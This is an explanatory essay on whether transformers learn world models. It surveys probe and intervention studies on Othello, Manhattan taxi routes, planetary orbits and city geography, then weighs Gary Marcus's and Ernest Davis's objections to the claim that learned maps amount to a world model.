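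The result holds for more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned similar board features, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that matches those features to the board without supervision.

### Valid turns and an incoherent street map

Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and ends only when the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of states.

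They propose stricter tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The tests rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two states are really different, some sequence of steps is possible from one but not from the other, though it may be long.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. Going north and then east can lead to the same street corner as going east and then north, so every route possible after one must be possible after the other. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history. They count a step as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%. The pair fails if any step of any continuation is not accepted after the second history.

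The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and uses the shortest continuations that are possible from the first state but not from the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to taxi routes in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained separate transformers, with 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters, on the shortest routes, on routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the street lengths, and on random walks. They also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT.

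| Training data | Legal next step | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 95% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first three models did well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of intersections that were not in its training data. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the last hidden state with 91% to 99% accuracy. A model can therefore behave incoherently even when a probe can decode the current location from its hidden state.

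The low compression scores need careful interpretation. A model that treats two equivalent histories consistently at 99.9% of steps would pass only about 30% of the time if tested on 30 continuations of 40 steps each. The histories in the taxi test also come from random walks, which are not in the training data of a model trained on shortest routes. Such a model should give a low probability to legal but wasteful turns, just as a model trained on championship games should give a low probability to legal but bad moves. The fairest test of the street map therefore uses the model trained on random walks, which still fails half the time.

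A further experiment shows that this model's mistakes are more than occasional random errors. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes the model generated, adding a false street only when a route required one. The reconstructed map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. They then built a second map from routes on the true map, with random errors added at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

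The weakness also showed when random legal turns replaced some of the models' choices. With 10% of choices replaced, the model trained on shortest routes completed only 8% of its journeys, while the model trained on random walks completed all of them. The random-walk model still completed 74% when three-quarters of its choices were replaced. Othello-GPT showed the same contrast between training on championship games and training on random games. Here, how many unusual situations the training data cover seems to matter more than the skill of the people who produced them.

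### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predict the planets' positions well but don't explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's law or only learn to predict positions.

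Their method, the inductive bias probe, measures how a model generalises from a small amount of new data. A simple example has five positions in a row, with moves left, right or stay. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2. Researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model further on a few labelled sequences. If the model relies on position, it should then give these two sequences the same label, even if neither was among the examples. Repeating this with many random labellings gives two scores:

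respects state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishes state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a model that always answers 0 would respect the state perfectly without distinguishing one state from another. With five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction for the next move had always been legal. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

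A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. It was then trained further on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. After this training, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

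A more direct test asked for the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After further training on examples of the true force, the model's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that these predictions followed. It found a different and meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

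Part of this test is unfair because the sun is so much heavier than the planets that a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. Jupiter shifts the sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (AU; 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun), which is less than the steps of about 0.014 AU in which the model received positions. The orbits therefore reveal a planet's acceleration much better than the force on it. This may explain some of the errors in the size of the force, but not why the implied law changed from sample to sample.

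*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to the embedding table. The orbit model divides each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gives each interval its own vector. These vectors start out random, so those of neighbouring intervals are no more alike than any others until training brings them together. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, that is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn, although intervals that planets rarely visit may account for much of it. The model can't compute accurate distances without accurate positions.

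In smaller experiments on sine waves, they found that the unexplained share of the variance follows

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals makes the unexplained share about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. Vectors longer than about eight numbers hardly helped. The effect of length seems to depend on the task, since *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* reports that tiny transformers could sort accurately with very short vectors but formed more faithful and consistent representations with longer ones.

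Liu and colleagues then gave transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to the positions during training, so that the models learned to recover from their own small errors. With a long context, these transformers fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continued it, as Kepler might have done. With a context of only the most recent positions, they developed representations of the force. This makes sense because the last two positions are enough to compute the next one from Newton's laws, but too few to fit an ellipse.

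Both kinds of transformer predict orbits, so good prediction doesn't determine which description a model learns. A model that fails a test for Newton's law may still have learned some structure, because Vafa and colleagues' test always compares a model with one description of the world.

Their Othello results illustrate the same point. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting the board, practically the same as an untrained one, and scored lower than the untrained one for distinguishing boards. Other results suggested that the Othello models group together boards with the same legal moves. These results are compatible with the interventions, because a hidden state that contains the board also contains other information, such as the order of the moves, which further training on a new task can use instead. The representation may be a world model for choosing moves without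 being one for other purposes.

### One map, seven tasks

Park's experiment with 5,075 cities directly tests whether different tasks share one representation. Park says a model has learned a world representation if a probe can recover the cities' coordinates from it. Neither the random city numbers in the input nor the answers contain a map in any simple form.

Models trained on different single tasks learned very different arrangements, but training on more tasks made the arrangements more alike. Park used centred kernel alignment, on which 1 is a perfect match, to compare models that had no tasks in common. In the later layers, the average rose to about 0.85 for models trained on two or three tasks each, well above the level for single tasks. Models could not learn one task, deciding whether two line segments cross, on its own, but they learned it easily together with any other task. Park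 suspects that the other task supplies coordinates that the crossing task can use.

A plausible reason for the convergence is that many arrangements of the cities may be good enough for one task, but fewer are good enough for several. However, the models all had the same architecture, so the result does not show that different kinds of model would converge too.

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis. Park took a model already trained on all seven tasks and trained it further on 100,000 examples of a single task involving Atlantis, along with some of its original data. If all the tasks use one map, learning where the new cities are for one task should help with the other six.

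Training on angles improved the model's answers about the invented cities of Atlantis on every other task, while training on distances improved them on none. Training on distances and a second task together often gave worse results than training on the second task alone. A probe trained on the real cities also misplaced the invented ones by nearly ten times as much when the model's training had included distances.

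A model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other region, so Atlantis's location did not cause the problem. When Park trained models on single tasks, the arrangement of cities learned from distances also resembled the others least. Park suggests that further training on distances stores the new cities along directions that the other tasks don't use, but has not identified the mechanism. A model can therefore use one map for seven tasks and still fail to update it for all of them when the world changes.

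### Predictions made before training

In 2026, a single researcher tested the hypothesis that a model's hidden states contain a feature if, and only if, the model needs it to predict the next token. The work covers seven small domains, including Othello, music by Bach and walks through city streets, with transformers of 0.27 million to 13 million parameters. Because it is easy to explain after an experiment why a model represents one property and not another, the researcher published some predictions before training the models.

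Both published predictions that a feature would be absent were wrong. In a maze, the next step depends on the current position and the goal, so the model doesn't need to keep track of where the path began. The researcher predicted that a probe for the starting cell would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one, but it scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one. The second prediction was that a running count of large responses would be absent in a model of web server request records. A probe for that count had an advantage of 0.22 over an untrained network, even after a correction for position in the sequence.

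After the maze result, the researcher also proposed that attention copies some early inputs forward whether or not they are useful. This idea correctly predicted that the size of the first web request would be decodable, but it does not explain the running count, which the model has to compute.

Evidence that a model has learned a map can be misleading, as the city walks show. A probe could read the rough location from the hidden states, and swapping hidden states between two walks changed the model's predictions accordingly. But nearly four-fifths of that effect was already present in the embedding table, before the first layer. Streets that often occur together had similar vectors, so the successful intervention did not show that the layers had computed a location.

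This is toy-scale work by one person, and the checks that the models had learned their tasks were weakest in the two domains with published predictions. It deserves attention mainly because the failures are clear. Without the published threshold of 0.10, the maze's gap of 0.15 could easily have been treated as a minor exception.

### Marcus's objection

With these cases in mind, we can spell out the argument from Gurnee and Tegmark's maps to a world model:

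1. A linear probe can recover the positions of places that were not in its training set.
2. It can do so because the hidden states themselves are arranged by position.
3. The model has built this arrangement, and word associations alone would not supply it.
4. The model uses the positions when it answers questions.
5. Its answers to different questions about a place are consistent with a single position.

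The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that language models learn roughly where places are, but denies that this amounts to a world model. In a reply to Gurnee and Tegmark, he writes that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". People often mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, so he isn't surprised that text reveals their rough locations, which much older methods had already shown. He thinks a model should support further tasks such as navigation, so a system that can't use its map for new inferences hardly has a model.

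The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, suggests a test. The published map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. If the language model uses this map, it should make matching errors when asked how far one of those cities is from a correctly placed one. Davis would bet heavily that it doesn't. He also notes that the map treats longitude as a number from −180 to 180, with no sign that the two ends meet.

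The objection about longitude applies more to the probe than to the language model. Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probe to predict longitude as an ordinary number, so its predictions could not wrap around, whatever the hidden states contained. Others have since fitted a globe to hidden states for the same places. The misplaced cities may also be the probe's errors. If the model gave the right distance for a city that the probe had put in the ocean, the model might not use the map, or the probe might have recovered the map inaccurately. The study of the night sky found a similar gap between the models' answers and a regression's.

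The contrast between learning correlations and having a model is also less sharp than it sounds. A printed map has no causal mechanism, but it is useful because its layout corresponds to the land. Othello-GPT was trained only on move sequences and learned a representation of the board that it uses to predict moves, so the objection can't hold for every system that learns from correlations.

It is stronger against the maps themselves. The second premise is only partly supported, because most of a probe's score can come from recognising the country, and probes fail on continents they were not trained on. Static embeddings weaken the third premise, although the order of places within countries suggests that transformers add something. Gurnee and Tegmark's only evidence for the fourth was their experiments on individual neurons, which involved dates or broad regions more than coordinates. The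 taxi models show that the fifth can fail even when a probe finds the right intersection 99% of the time.

An intervention would be a better test than Davis's, because it doesn't depend on the probe's mistakes. Researchers could shift the hidden state for Chicago towards the position of Denver, without changing anything else in it, and then ask the model for Chicago's time zone, its distance from New York and the nearest large city. If the model has one map and uses it, all three answers should change to fit the same new place. If only the time zone changes, the shift has probably altered Chicago's association with a region.
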